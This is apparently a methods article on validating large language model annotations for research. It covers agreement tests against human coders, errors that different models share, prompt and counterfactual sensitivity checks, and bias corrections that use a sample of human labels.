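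The practice continues, however. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* (2026) reports that agreement on positive samples improved to 95.3% after further testing of 62 discrepant results. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (2023) handles the problem better, because it reports what an investigation of the discrepancies found but does not use those findings to recalculate the test's performance.

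Annotation researchers could do the same, or they could add a random sample of the undisputed posts to the recheck. In the example, an expert who also read half of the 176 undisputed posts would expect to find four shared mistakes. Doubling that gives eight, and subtracting them brings the estimate back to 90%. Researchers should give the expert the disputed and undisputed posts in random order, without the earlier labels. Even then, an expert who misreads blunt posts in the same way will miss the shared mistakes.

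### Could the model replace one of the coders?

Researchers can't tell from a kappa or F1 value alone whether a model is good enough, because the best achievable score depends on how hard the task is. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggest instead testing whether the model matches the rest of a group of annotators about as well as a member of the group does. They recommend at least three annotators, who usually need to label 50 to 100 randomly chosen texts.

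1. The researcher sets aside one person. For each text, the researcher calculates how many of the remaining people agree with the model and how many agree with the person set aside.
2. The researcher counts the share of texts on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. A statistical test determines whether the model's share is significantly greater than the person's share minus an allowance, ε (epsilon). The allowance reflects the fact that the model is cheaper.
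4. The researcher repeats this for every person and corrects for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. The choice can decide the result. Suppose that on 100 posts the model does better than the person on 8, the person does better on 12, and they tie on 80. Ties count for both, so the shares are 88% for the model and 92% for the person. With an ε of 0.15 the model wins (p = 0.008), but with 0.1 it does not (p = 0.09). A model can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces. The allowance is largest for experts because they cost the most, even though their labels are usually the best. Researchers should at least choose ε before they see the results.

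Calderon and colleagues tried six models, all now old, on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. But one pass exposed a weakness. When experts rated whether summaries were consistent with their sources, they gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral, a small model that also gave mostly top scores, passed on this task, while most of the others failed. Yet across the whole dataset, which included ratings of three other qualities, Mistral's ratings correlated at only 0.12 with the experts'.

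Suppose a third person joins the two coders in the earlier example of 200 posts and agrees with each of them as often as they agree with each other. All three call the same six posts hostile, each pair flags four more that the third person does not, and each person alone flags another six. A program that labels every post "not hostile" would match any two of these coders better than the third does on six posts, worse on six and equally well on 188. It would easily pass, even with an ε of 0.1, without finding any hostile posts. Calderon and colleagues propose reweighting the texts when labels are this unbalanced, and researchers with rare labels should do so.

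A successor to the test handles this case better. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) calculates alpha for a panel of people, then again after the model's label replaces one person's label on each text. By default, the test allows disagreement, measured as 1 − alpha, to rise by no more than 10%. The program that never labels a text "hostile" would fail, because it would lower alpha from about 0.45 to 0.20. The test also works when different people label different texts, as often happens in crowdsourcing.

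Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets covering text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 35.3% of 201 model and dataset combinations, or 47.3% when each model used its best prompt. Omar and colleagues warn that a model can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of annotators. This matters for hate speech, where Calderon and colleagues note that often only one annotator, frequently from an underrepresented group, recognises the offence.

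### Models and people across 14 studies

Both tests treat the labels people agree on as the best available standard. Nakamura and colleagues question whether human labels deserve priority when people and models disagree. They compared three coders with 13 models on one yes-or-no label from each of the 14 political science studies, using 100 random texts per study. The three coders, who were the paper's own authors, used the same codebooks as the models and skipped calibration so that they would have no guidance the models lacked. Another 165 people, recruited online, each labelled 20 texts from one study.

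Apart from one older model, the models agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another, even in the seven studies with less human agreement. In those studies, the coders' average alpha was 0.28, and the newer models' agreement with them ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. Crowd workers agreed with the coders less than the models did, with an average alpha of 0.20 compared with 0.33 for the models on the same texts.

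Models also disagreed more often on the texts that divided the human coders. In the seven studies with more human agreement, two models picked at random would differ on roughly 8% of the texts where the coders were unanimous and on 25% of those where the coders were split. Crowd workers disagreed more on the split texts too.

Specialists also disagreed. For two of the studies, Nakamura and colleagues recruited five specialists to label 20 texts per study. The specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where the models agreed most, but only 60% of the time on texts where the models agreed least.

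These results are good evidence that a researcher should not automatically count a disagreement as the model's error. Nakamura and colleagues also see little reason to prefer attentive human coders on quality alone, which is harder to accept. In half of the studies, the coders agreed with one another so poorly that matching them was an easy test, and the researchers acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed better. In three studies, however, the coders disagreed with the original annotators no more than with one another, so their labels were not unusually poor.

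A text can also be difficult without being ambiguous. Many people and models may mislabel a long sentence with a double negative, even though the codebook gives only one correct label for it. Disagreement helps a researcher find both kinds of text but does not show whether a particular text is ambiguous or just difficult.

### Similar agreement, different errors

Average agreement can be equal even when there is a small error in one direction, and 100 texts per study are too few to rule out such an error. In the earlier example of the two parties, even 200 posts were barely enough to detect a 10-point difference in wrong flags. Pooling the 14 studies would not solve this, because each has its own concept, codebook and groups to compare.

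An error in one direction may also do more harm when a model makes it. Large projects often divide the coding among several people, whose different biases partly cancel out, but a single model applies the same bias to all 10,000 posts. So a model can agree with other coders as often as a typical coder does and still give a worse estimate than a team of such coders would.

Human labels can also be wrong. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* recommends that laboratories report "agreement" instead of accuracy terms when the reference test is imperfect. The same practice would be sensible for annotation. When a model and a coder disagree, someone who doesn't know which label came from the model can check the codebook. If a rule settles the case, one of the labels is an error. If no rule does, the codebook has a gap, and calling either label an error would be arbitrary.

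### What a clearer codebook can fix

Nakamura and colleagues tested whether filling such gaps improves agreement. In one study, coders classified advice to American presidents during Cold War crises by whether it was about an adversary's politics. Many passages discussed politics and military action together. The revised codebook defined political content more fully, gave examples, and had coders count a passage with a political focus even if it mentioned military causes.

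With the longer instructions, the coders' alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached similar agreement with the coders, but two small models did worse. The coders may have improved partly through practice, because the same three people labelled the same texts twice, and one of them had written the new rules.

The crowd workers provide a cleaner test because the researchers randomly assigned them to the old or new codebook. Alpha among the workers was 0.05 with the old codebook and 0.36 with the new one. Their percent agreement with the three coders was also higher with the new codebook (66% versus 60%), but not significantly so. With only 22 workers, the size of the benefit is uncertain, but the result supports the idea that unclear instructions cause some apparent labelling error.

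Higher agreement is not always an improvement. A rule to code every unclear post as "not hostile" would make coders agree more but lower the measured level of hostility. If unclear posts were more common in one party, the rule would also distort the comparison between parties. Nakamura and colleagues found that majority voting has a similar limit. Combining the three coders' labels raised the models' average alpha with them by 0.08, but this does not show that the combined labels were more accurate, since a vote can override a reasonable minority reading.

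### Putting limits on what ambiguity can change

Some texts remain ambiguous under any usable codebook. For these, Nakamura and colleagues propose "ambiguity-aware bounds", which show how far a result could move if someone chose different defensible labels. For the share of hostile posts, the limits are:

lower limit = clearly hostile posts / all posts

upper limit = (clearly hostile posts + ambiguous posts) / all posts

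Suppose that 15% of Party A's posts and 20% of Party B's are clearly hostile, and that another 8% of each party's posts are ambiguous. Party A's hostile share could be anywhere from 15% to 23%, and Party B's from 20% to 28%. Party B's share could therefore be anywhere from 3 points lower than Party A's to 13 points higher. A researcher who forced every post into a category would report a single gap and hide this uncertainty.

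The researcher can calculate the bounds without having people read the whole collection. Several models label every text, and the researcher treats strong disagreement among them as a sign of ambiguity. People then judge a random subset, and the researcher uses their judgments to correct the models' count. For example, suppose the models disagree strongly on 1,000 of 10,000 posts. In a random sample of 200, people find 24 ambiguous posts, while the models disagree strongly on 20. Scaled up to the whole collection, the difference of 4 becomes 200 posts, which raises the estimate from 1,000 ambiguous posts to 1,200.

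Nakamura and colleagues applied the bounds to a study of which countries present climate change as a security issue in United Nations speeches. The coders read 200 of the 4,525 passages and judged 24 ambiguous. In one, the speaker called climate change "a grave threat to humankind's survival" without mentioning security. Different defensible labels for the ambiguous passages could reverse the direction of an estimated relationship between a country's characteristics and its use of security language.

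The bounds describe extreme cases. One end of the range for the two parties requires every ambiguous post from Party A to be hostile and every one from Party B to be civil, which is unlikely. The bounds are most useful when the conclusion holds at both extremes. They also depend on people recognising which texts are ambiguous. If the models and the coders all confidently but wrongly labelled Party B's blunt posts as hostile, none of those posts would count as ambiguous, and the bounds would be too narrow.

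## What can sensitivity checks reveal without more human labels?

A sensitivity check repeats an analysis under other reasonable choices or assumptions to see whether the conclusion holds. Rerunning a study with other prompts and models can show that its result is fragile. If swapping a detail that should not matter, such as a party's name, changes a label, at least one of the two labels is wrong. But passing these checks does not prove that the labels are right, because a model can make the same mistake under every prompt, and different models often share mistakes.

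### Rerunning the study with other prompts and models

The researcher lists a set of reasonable prompts and models, runs every combination on the same texts, and repeats the study's final analysis with each set of labels. This is a form of multiverse analysis. With five prompts and four models, the political scientist would get 20 estimates of the gap in hostility between the two parties and publish all 20. The choice of prompt and model would matter little if the estimates ranged from 6 to 9 points, but if they ranged from −2 to 9, reporting only the 9 would mislead readers.

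*Benchmark Illusion* gives an example from a study of Russian state television. Human coders' labels had shown that the news mentioned Russian officials more often alongside good economic news than bad. When eight models relabelled the same news, some reproduced this result, but two gave the opposite one. One pair of models whose estimates had opposite signs disagreed on half of the news fragments. Comparing the models shows that the finding depends on which one is used, but it doesn't show which one is right.

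Researchers should choose their prompts and models before they see any results. *Large Language Model Hacking* could make 98.1% of the real differences disappear by choosing among only the prompt and model combinations it tested. It recommends registering the choices in advance and reporting every combination tried. Registration prevents a researcher from picking a convenient result, but the registered model may still be a poor one. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), which ran a multiverse analysis of a published text-classification study, found it hard to justify a choice of model beforehand, partly because larger models did not perform better.

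A cheaper version measures only how stable the labels are. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, describe two measurements:

1. The researcher runs the same prompt many times on the same texts and calculates Krippendorff's alpha, treating each run as a coder.
2. A separate program paraphrases the prompt, at first closely and then more loosely. The researcher calculates alpha again, treating each paraphrase as a coder.

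They suggest an alpha of 0.8 as a rough benchmark. If alpha is lower with close paraphrases, the prompt, the construct or the data may need work before anyone pays for human labels. They tried the method on 12 labelling tasks, mainly with GPT-3.5, which is now very old. Most tasks were stable when the prompt stayed the same, but several, including judging the tone of news articles, became unstable with fairly close paraphrases. On a survey question about the most important political issue, the main problem was badly formatted replies, and removing them raised agreement sharply. A small version of the check cost about $3.

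Researchers can also reorder the answer options or reverse the question to see whether the labels change. Li (2025), in *Old Experience Helps*, had three Llama models sort 816 biomedical papers by their main contribution. Reordering the options, or asking which contributions were *not* the main one, changed about 5 to 25% of the labels. With the medium-sized model's original labels, papers labeled as technical advances received significantly fewer citations than those labeled as new findings (a coefficient of −0.446, p = 0.009). With labels from the reversed question, the difference almost disappeared (−0.071, p = 0.69).

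Li found that in the rarer categories, the labels that changed were sometimes more accurate than those that did not. Discarding the labels that change could therefore remove some of the better ones and make rare categories even rarer.

### Why stable answers can be consistently wrong

Stability testing can show whether a model codes text repeatably, but stability is not evidence of validity. Törnberg once described such testing as a "useful shortcut" to finding out whether a model can code reliably "without the need for a validation procedure", which is reasonable if "reliably" means repeatably. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg later wrote that a highly stable classifier can still be wrong.

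A model's error on a text has a systematic part, which is the same in every run, and a fluctuation, which varies. For R runs:

average error = systematic error + (sum of the fluctuations / R)

As R grows, the fluctuations tend to cancel out, but the systematic error remains. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) makes this point about models that grade answers, and it applies equally to labels.

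A majority vote over repeated runs can make errors more likely. If a model calls a blunt but civil post "hostile" in 90% of runs, a single run has a 10% chance of labelling it correctly, but a vote over 25 independent runs has almost none. Voting helps when the model calls a civil post hostile in only 20% of runs.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, drew 50 answers per question from many combinations of model and settings. In one set of results on GPQA Diamond, a test of very difficult science questions, the answers were highly consistent in 77% of cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Most annotation is easier, so the error rate would probably be lower, but consistency still wouldn't guarantee that an answer is correct.

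### Mistakes that different models share

Using several models would solve this problem if the models made different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Among the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer.

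| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as correct. This is a problem for Bisbee and Spirling's suggestion that a leading model could supply the trusted labels for checking a weaker one.

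*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 models it examined got wrong. On some of these, all 37 gave the same wrong answer.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, studied a task closer to annotation. Nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

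independent votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

The nine models gave a unanimous label on 319 items, and 90.9% of those labels were correct. A majority vote across all items was 72.0% accurate, so agreement is some evidence that a label is correct. But the best single model was about as accurate as the majority vote. The shared errors also favored one label. "Contradiction" was the right answer for only 16.5% of items, yet wrongly choosing it accounted for 51% of the confusions on items that every model got wrong.

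Some of these items may be ambiguous, because Kohli deliberately included many that people disagreed on. Researchers can ask people to review the texts that models disagree on, as Nakamura and colleagues propose, but the texts that models agree on still need some checking.

We can calculate how many mistakes a second model would leave unchallenged. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ (rho), then:

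share both get wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose each model wrongly flags 15% of Party B's 4,000 civil posts, or 600 posts. If their errors were independent, both models would flag only 90 of the same posts. If their errors had a correlation of 0.4, close to Kohli's average, the overlap would be 294 posts, so the second model would confirm almost half of the first model's false alarms.

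In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found that mixing model families does little to reduce shared errors. They measured errors with probes, small programs that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of probe that share rose slightly.

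Sensitivity checks can also prove some shared errors without human labels. The researcher asks a model about a claim and its opposite in separate prompts, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and if two models accept both, they have made the same error. For annotation, the researcher could ask whether a post is hostile and, separately, whether it is civil, if the codebook defines these as exact opposites.

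This test misses consistent mistakes. If a model labels a civil post hostile and also answers no when asked whether the post is civil, its answers are wrong but consistent. After Gorbett and colleagues adjusted for the models' tendency to answer yes, the test exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models' written answers accepted. The rest were consistent mistakes.

### Changing a detail that should not matter

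A researcher can test directly for a suspected bias by changing one irrelevant detail and keeping everything else the same. For the politicians' posts, the steps would be:

1. Take 200 posts and remove anything that identifies the author's party.
2. Have the model label each post once as a post by Party A and once as a post by Party B.
3. Count the labels that change in each direction.
4. Run one version twice, to see how many labels change by chance.

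Suppose the model labels 14 posts hostile only when they are attributed to Party B, and 4 only when they are attributed to Party A. If the party name made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. The words are identical, so if party is irrelevant under the codebook, at least one label in each changed pair must be wrong. The test therefore exposes errors without human labels, although it doesn't show which label is wrong.

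*Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, the party-name experiment described earlier, found large shifts in four models from 2024 or earlier. Attributing a statement about immigration to the Greens made a "positive" label 13.9 percentage points more likely than giving no party. Attributing it to the far-right FPÖ made a "negative" label 17.2 points more likely. Unlike the human coders, the models also responded to the names of the two centrist parties.

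Repeated runs would not have revealed this bias, because it was consistent from run to run. The experiment ran every prompt ten times, and agreement between runs was mostly above 0.8 and close to 1 for the Llama models.

The test's main weakness is that it covers only the detail the researcher changes. In the running example, the model wrongly flags more of Party B's civil posts because Party B's politicians write bluntly. Swapping the party names wouldn't change that blunt style, so every label could stay the same and the model would pass. The researcher could rewrite civil posts in a blunter style, but then someone would have to check that the rewritten posts were still civil.

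### Removing the evidence

In a related test, the researcher deletes the passage that a label depends on and runs the model again, with "cannot determine" as an allowed answer. For example, the researcher might cut a post down to "A Party B politician commented on the housing bill". If the model still labels it "hostile", it must be relying on something other than what the politician wrote. The celebrity names discussed earlier exposed errors in the same way, because one model supplied an occupation that the texts had left out.

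The option to abstain is important because a model that is forced to guess may guess consistently. In one of Barrie and colleagues' tasks, a model predicted from a short profile whether an American had voted for Biden or Trump. When they removed political details, such as party, the labels became much less stable. That instability was a useful warning, but the prompt allowed only two answers, so the model had to guess, and one that always guessed "Biden" would have looked perfectly stable.

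Researchers also need to run the same prompt on complete texts, because a model can abstain when it should not. When Feng and colleagues had models grade answers to factual questions, 79 to 89% of the answers the models marked "cannot judge" were correct. If a model abstained more often on one party's posts, dropping the posts it abstained on could bias the comparison, just as dropping refusals could.

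### How large an error would erase the finding?

Tipping-point analysis starts from the published result and works backwards. In the running example, the model labels 22% of Party A's posts and 30% of Party B's as hostile. The researcher assumes that the parties are equally hostile and that recall is the same for both, and then calculates how different the false-positive rates would have to be to produce the 8-point gap:

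difference in false-positive rates = observed gap / (1 − true hostile share)

If 20% of each party's posts are truly hostile, a 10-point difference in false-positive rates (0.08 / 0.80) would account for the entire 8-point gap, for example 5% for Party A and 15% for Party B. Trying several values for the true share is worthwhile because the researcher does not know it. The table assumes a recall of 90%.

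| True hostile share in both parties | False positives, Party A | False positives, Party B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.4% | 26.8% | 8.4 points |
| 10% | 14.4% | 23.3% | 8.9 points |
| 20% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 10.0 points |
| 24% | 0.5% | 11.1% | 10.5 points |

The required difference in false-positive rates is between 8 and 11 points throughout, but a smaller difference would make the result non-significant. The confidence interval for the gap runs from about 6.3 to 9.7 points, so an error that added 6.3 points would bring the interval's lower end to zero. If the true share is 20%, a 7.9-point difference in false-positive rates would produce an error of that size.

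Unequal recall could also produce the gap, but the difference would have to be much larger. If 20% of posts are truly hostile and false-positive rates are equal, recall would have to differ by 0.08 / 0.20, or 40 percentage points. A 5-point difference in false-positive rates combined with a 20-point difference in recall would also produce the 8-point gap.

The researcher must then judge whether errors of this size are plausible. A 10-point difference is plausible because Yue and Vance found a 39-point difference between comments with no "you" and comments with several second-person words. The 200-post validation sample in the earlier example also gave a range of 1 to 19 points for the difference, which includes 10. If the model had labelled 60% of Party B's posts hostile, the false-positive rates would have to differ by 47.5 points, and the finding would be much harder to dismiss.

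Such errors are plausible even when overall accuracy is high. *Benchmark Illusion* simulates a drug study in which an AI annotator reads 10,000 patient records for side effects. The drug's true effect is 1.0 on the regression's scale.

| Simulated annotator | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gets 15% of all labels wrong at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects with the drug, 1% without it | 93.6% | 0.37 |
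| Misses 3% of side effects with the drug, 30% without it | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The two more accurate annotators give worse estimates, with errors in opposite directions. Tipping-point analysis can show that a finding is vulnerable to errors like these, but researchers need a sample of trusted labels to tell whether the model makes them.

### Turning labels back into text

Ludwig and colleagues argue that researchers can deal with a model's measurement error only by collecting validation data and modelling the errors. Their advice to anyone who cannot do this is "don't". *Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, proposes an alternative for cases where human labels are unavailable or unreliable, based on the idea that a good label should help a model write something similar to the original text.

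1. The model labels a passage, for example as "negative".
2. The model writes many new passages of the same type and length from that label.
3. Software converts all the passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how similar the new ones are to the original.
4. The label fails if the original is less similar to the new passages than nearly all of them are to one another.

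The test is valid only if the model has two other abilities. It must be able to write a passage from a label and then recover that label from the passage, which Hansen calls annotation backtranslation. It must also write passages with clearly different meanings for different labels, which Hansen calls separation.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled a passage about market risks from a bank's annual report as negative. It then wrote 100 negative passages and labelled all 100 correctly. The original passage's similarity score was 0.623, barely above the cut-off of 0.620, so the label passed. The model also wrongly labelled the same passage as discussing investments. The test caught this mistake because the label scored 0.55, below the cut-off of 0.59.

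Sensitivity checks may be most useful for revealing problems with the labels themselves. When the model used a five-point scale to label passages it had written to be "mostly negative", it chose that label only 5 to 7% of the time. This gives researchers good reason to use a simpler scale, and they can discover it without any human labels.

Hansen also tried the method on 200 sentences from financial news that people had already labelled. The model's label differed from the human one on 36, all of which people had labelled neutral. In this group, about half of the model's "positive" labels and all of its "negative" ones passed the test. Hansen concludes that the model picked up economic meaning that people had missed. This is possible, but the same model labelled the sentences and wrote the comparison passages, so if it misapplies "positive", the error could have affected both.

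Hansen accepts that opposite biases in labelling and writing could cancel out and hide an error, but considers this highly unlikely. A simpler failure seems more likely. Suppose a model treats bluntness as hostility. It labels a blunt but civil post "hostile", and it writes blunt posts when asked for hostile ones. The wrong label would pass every part of the test, because the new posts resemble the original, the model labels them "hostile" too, and they differ clearly from the polite posts it writes as "civil".

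The test can also reject good labels. The model correctly labelled a bank's earnings call as discussing technology, but that label failed the test. Results also depend on the prompt used to write the new passages and on the software that measures similarity. The test might not work at all for the politicians' posts, because a model that can recognise hate speech may refuse to write it.

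## Can human labels correct the result as well as grade the model?

Researchers can use a random sample of human labels to estimate how far the model's errors push a result up or down, then subtract that amount. On average this removes the bias even if the model is poor, as long as the human labels are right and every text had a known chance of entering the sample. But the corrected result has a wider confidence interval and may be too imprecise to detect a modest difference.

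### Subtracting the average error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a large set of model labels with a small set of human ones. For an average, such as the share of hostile posts, their formula is:

corrected share = average model label in the whole collection − average of (model label − human label) in the sample

"Hostile" counts as 1 and "not hostile" as 0, so the difference in the second term is 1 for a wrong flag, −1 for a miss and 0 when the model and the person agree. Survey statisticians have long used this calculation and call it the difference estimator. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend it to medians and regression coefficients.

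In the running example, the two parties are equally hostile, but the model wrongly flags 5% of Party A's civil posts and 15% of Party B's. Suppose people label 200 random posts from each party, and the counts match their expected values. They will find that the model wrongly flagged 8 of Party A's posts and 24 of Party B's, and missed 4 hostile posts from each. Its average error is therefore (8 − 4) / 200, or 2 percentage points, for Party A and (24 − 4) / 200, or 10 percentage points, for Party B.

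| | Party A | Party B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's hostile share | 22% | 30% | 8 points |
| Average error in the sample | 2 points | 10 points | 8 points |
| Corrected hostile share | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| Standard error after correction | 1.8 points | 2.6 points | 3.2 points |
| Standard error with human labels alone | 2.8 points | 2.8 points | 4.0 points |

The false gap disappears on average, though a single sample could easily leave a gap of 3 points in either direction. With n human labels and N texts in the collection, the standard error for each party is:

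standard error = √[variance of (model label − human label) / n + variance of model label / N]

The first term matters most because n is small. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows how to calculate it from the model's error rates. For yes-or-no labels, the variance of the error is the share of texts the model mislabels minus the square of its average error. For Party B, that is 0.14 − 0.10², or 0.13. The human labels have a variance of 0.16, so the correction gives a more precise estimate than those labels alone.

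A researcher without the model would need about 310 human labels per party to match this precision. The 10,000 model labels therefore add as much precision as about 110 extra human labels per party, which is useful but a small gain for so many labels. The corrected 95% interval for the gap runs from about −6 to 6 points. The uncorrected interval, from 6.3 to 9.7 points, is much narrower but does not contain the true gap of zero.

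### Giving a poor model less weight

Simple subtraction can do worse than ignoring the model. Suppose a model mislabels 20% of a party's posts, with as many wrong flags as misses. These errors cancel out, so the model's estimate of the share of hostile posts is right before any correction. But the errors have a variance of 0.20, compared with 0.16 for the human labels, so the corrected estimate is noisier than one from the human labels alone. With 200 human labels, the standard error would be 3.2 points after correction and 2.8 points without the model.

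Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, found this problem with fairly current models. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B on data about hate speech and protest events. With all three models, simple subtraction gave slightly less accurate regression estimates than the human labels alone.

A tuning weight, λ (lambda), solves most of this problem. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula:

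corrected share = λ × average model label in the collection + average of (human label − λ × model label) in the sample

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary subtraction, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. Any fixed value gives the right answer on average, so researchers can choose the one that gives the smallest standard error. The result is then at least as precise as the human labels alone. In the running example, the best values of λ are about 0.76 for Party A and 0.55 for Party B, where the model is less reliable. They reduce the standard error of the gap from 3.2 to about 2.7 points. In practice, researchers estimate λ from the sample, so the guarantee holds only approximately when the sample is small.

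### Adjusting each label

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, correct the individual labels before the final analysis. They call their method design-based supervised learning. For each text that a person has labelled, the adjusted label is:

adjusted label = prediction + (human label − prediction) / probability of selection

For every text outside the sample, the adjusted label is the prediction, which in the simplest version is the model's own label. Each post in the running example had a 200 in 5,000 chance of selection, or 0.04, so dividing by that probability multiplies the difference between the human label and the prediction by 25. A sampled post that the model wrongly flagged as hostile gets an adjusted label of 1 + 25 × (0 − 1) = −24, and a sampled hostile post that it missed gets 0 + 25 × (1 − 0) = 25.

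These values make no sense as labels for single posts, but they add up to the right total. The model flagged 1,500 of Party B's posts. Subtracting 600 for the 24 wrong flags in the sample and adding 100 for the 4 misses gives 1,000 hostile posts, or 20%.

The method works even with a badly biased model because the prediction cancels out. Suppose a text has a probability π of selection. Over many possible samples, the correction for that text is (human label − prediction) / π in a share π of them and zero in the rest. The average adjusted label is therefore:

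prediction + π × (human label − prediction) / π = human label

This is true whether the prediction is good, poor or biased against one party, but only if the researcher knows π and it is above zero for every text. A researcher who hand-picks odd-looking posts does not know π. One who labels only the posts on which the model is least confident gives the other posts no chance of selection, so mistakes among them stay in the result. Very small probabilities are valid but produce very large adjustments, which make the result noisy.

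Egami and colleagues usually improve on the model's label by training a second program to predict the human label from it and other facts about the text. In the running example, this program could learn that 82% of flagged posts from Party A are truly hostile but only 60% of those from Party B. A prediction of 0.60 needs smaller corrections than a prediction of 1, so the result is less noisy. With a method called cross-fitting, the researcher divides the texts into groups and predicts each group with a program trained on the others, so that a text's human label doesn't influence its own prediction.

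Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that nobody used the sample to build the system that makes the predictions, and the prompt is part of that system. Researchers who revise the prompt on the same sample will subtract too little, so they need to keep tuning and test texts separate here too.

### How well the corrections work in practice

Egami and colleagues first simulated a regression with labels that were 90% accurate. Without correction, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. They then tested their method on 18 real datasets. On 17 of these, they estimated how common a label was, using 100 human labels and an open model called Flan-UL2. The table shows three of the tasks. "Typical error" is the root mean squared error in percentage points, which combines bias with random variation.

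| | Misinformation | Emotion | Power relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 77.6% | 70.3% | 60.8% |
| 95% intervals containing the truth, uncorrected | 0.6% | 67.2% | 0.0% |
| 95% intervals containing the truth, corrected | 96.2% | 94.0% | 94.8% |
| Typical error, uncorrected | 9.2 | 2.9 | 26.6 |
| Typical error, human labels alone | 5.0 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| Typical error, corrected | 4.3 | 3.2 | 4.9 |

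The correction made the intervals trustworthy on all three tasks, but the weak model for power relations added almost nothing to the 100 human labels. On the emotion task, the uncorrected estimate was the closest to the truth on average, with a bias of about 2 points, which is less than the random variation in an estimate based on 100 labels. A researcher with no human labels could not have known the bias was so small, and the reported intervals would still have been too narrow.

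Better models may make this pattern more common. When Wang and Li used Claude Sonnet 5 to label protest events, the typical error was 3.5 points without correction, 4.3 after correction with a form of design-based supervised learning, and 5.2 with 450 human labels alone. Correction helped on hate speech, where the typical error was 5.5 points without it, 4.8 with it, and 5.2 with human labels alone.

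Ludwig and colleagues show that for a linear regression with the model's label as the outcome, the correction takes two regressions. The researcher regresses the model's labels on the variables of interest, regresses the model's errors on the same variables in the human-labelled sample, and subtracts the second set of coefficients from the first. In the running example, both regressions give Party B a coefficient of 8 points, so the corrected coefficient is zero. The correction is more complicated when the label is an explanatory variable.

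They tested this on 10,000 bills from the US Congress whose policy topics trained coders had already labelled. In each of 1,000 repetitions, they drew 5,000 of the bills and revealed the human labels for 250 of those. They did this for many combinations of topic, variable, model and prompt, and counted how often a 95% interval contained the coefficient from the human labels of all 10,000 bills.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5-nano |
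|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected, median combination | 92.0% | 77.9% |
| Uncorrected, 5th percentile | 63.7% | 38.7% |
| Corrected, median combination | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Corrected, 5th percentile | 90.2% | 90.6% |

With GPT-4o, skipping the correction would have done little harm for a typical combination, but a researcher would have had no way to tell a typical combination from a bad one. The corrected estimates were more accurate on average than estimates from the 250 human labels alone, and results were similar with only 125 labels.

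Ludwig and colleagues point out that correction also gives researchers less room to search for a prompt that produces the answer they want, because all corrected results estimate the same quantity, whichever prompt produced the labels. The corrected estimates still vary by chance, though, so a dishonest researcher could report the most convenient one.

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compares prediction-powered inference with design-based supervised learning. It uses four datasets and four annotation models, including DeepSeek v3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and repeats each test 250 times. The goal is to recover the coefficients of a logistic regression fitted to expert labels for every text.

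On average, both methods came closer to those coefficients than a small set of expert labels did alone. Design-based supervised learning usually did best. But on a dataset about misinformation, it did worse than both prediction-powered inference and the expert labels alone at every sample size. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues ruled out several technical causes but could not explain the failure, and agreement between the models and the experts did not predict it.

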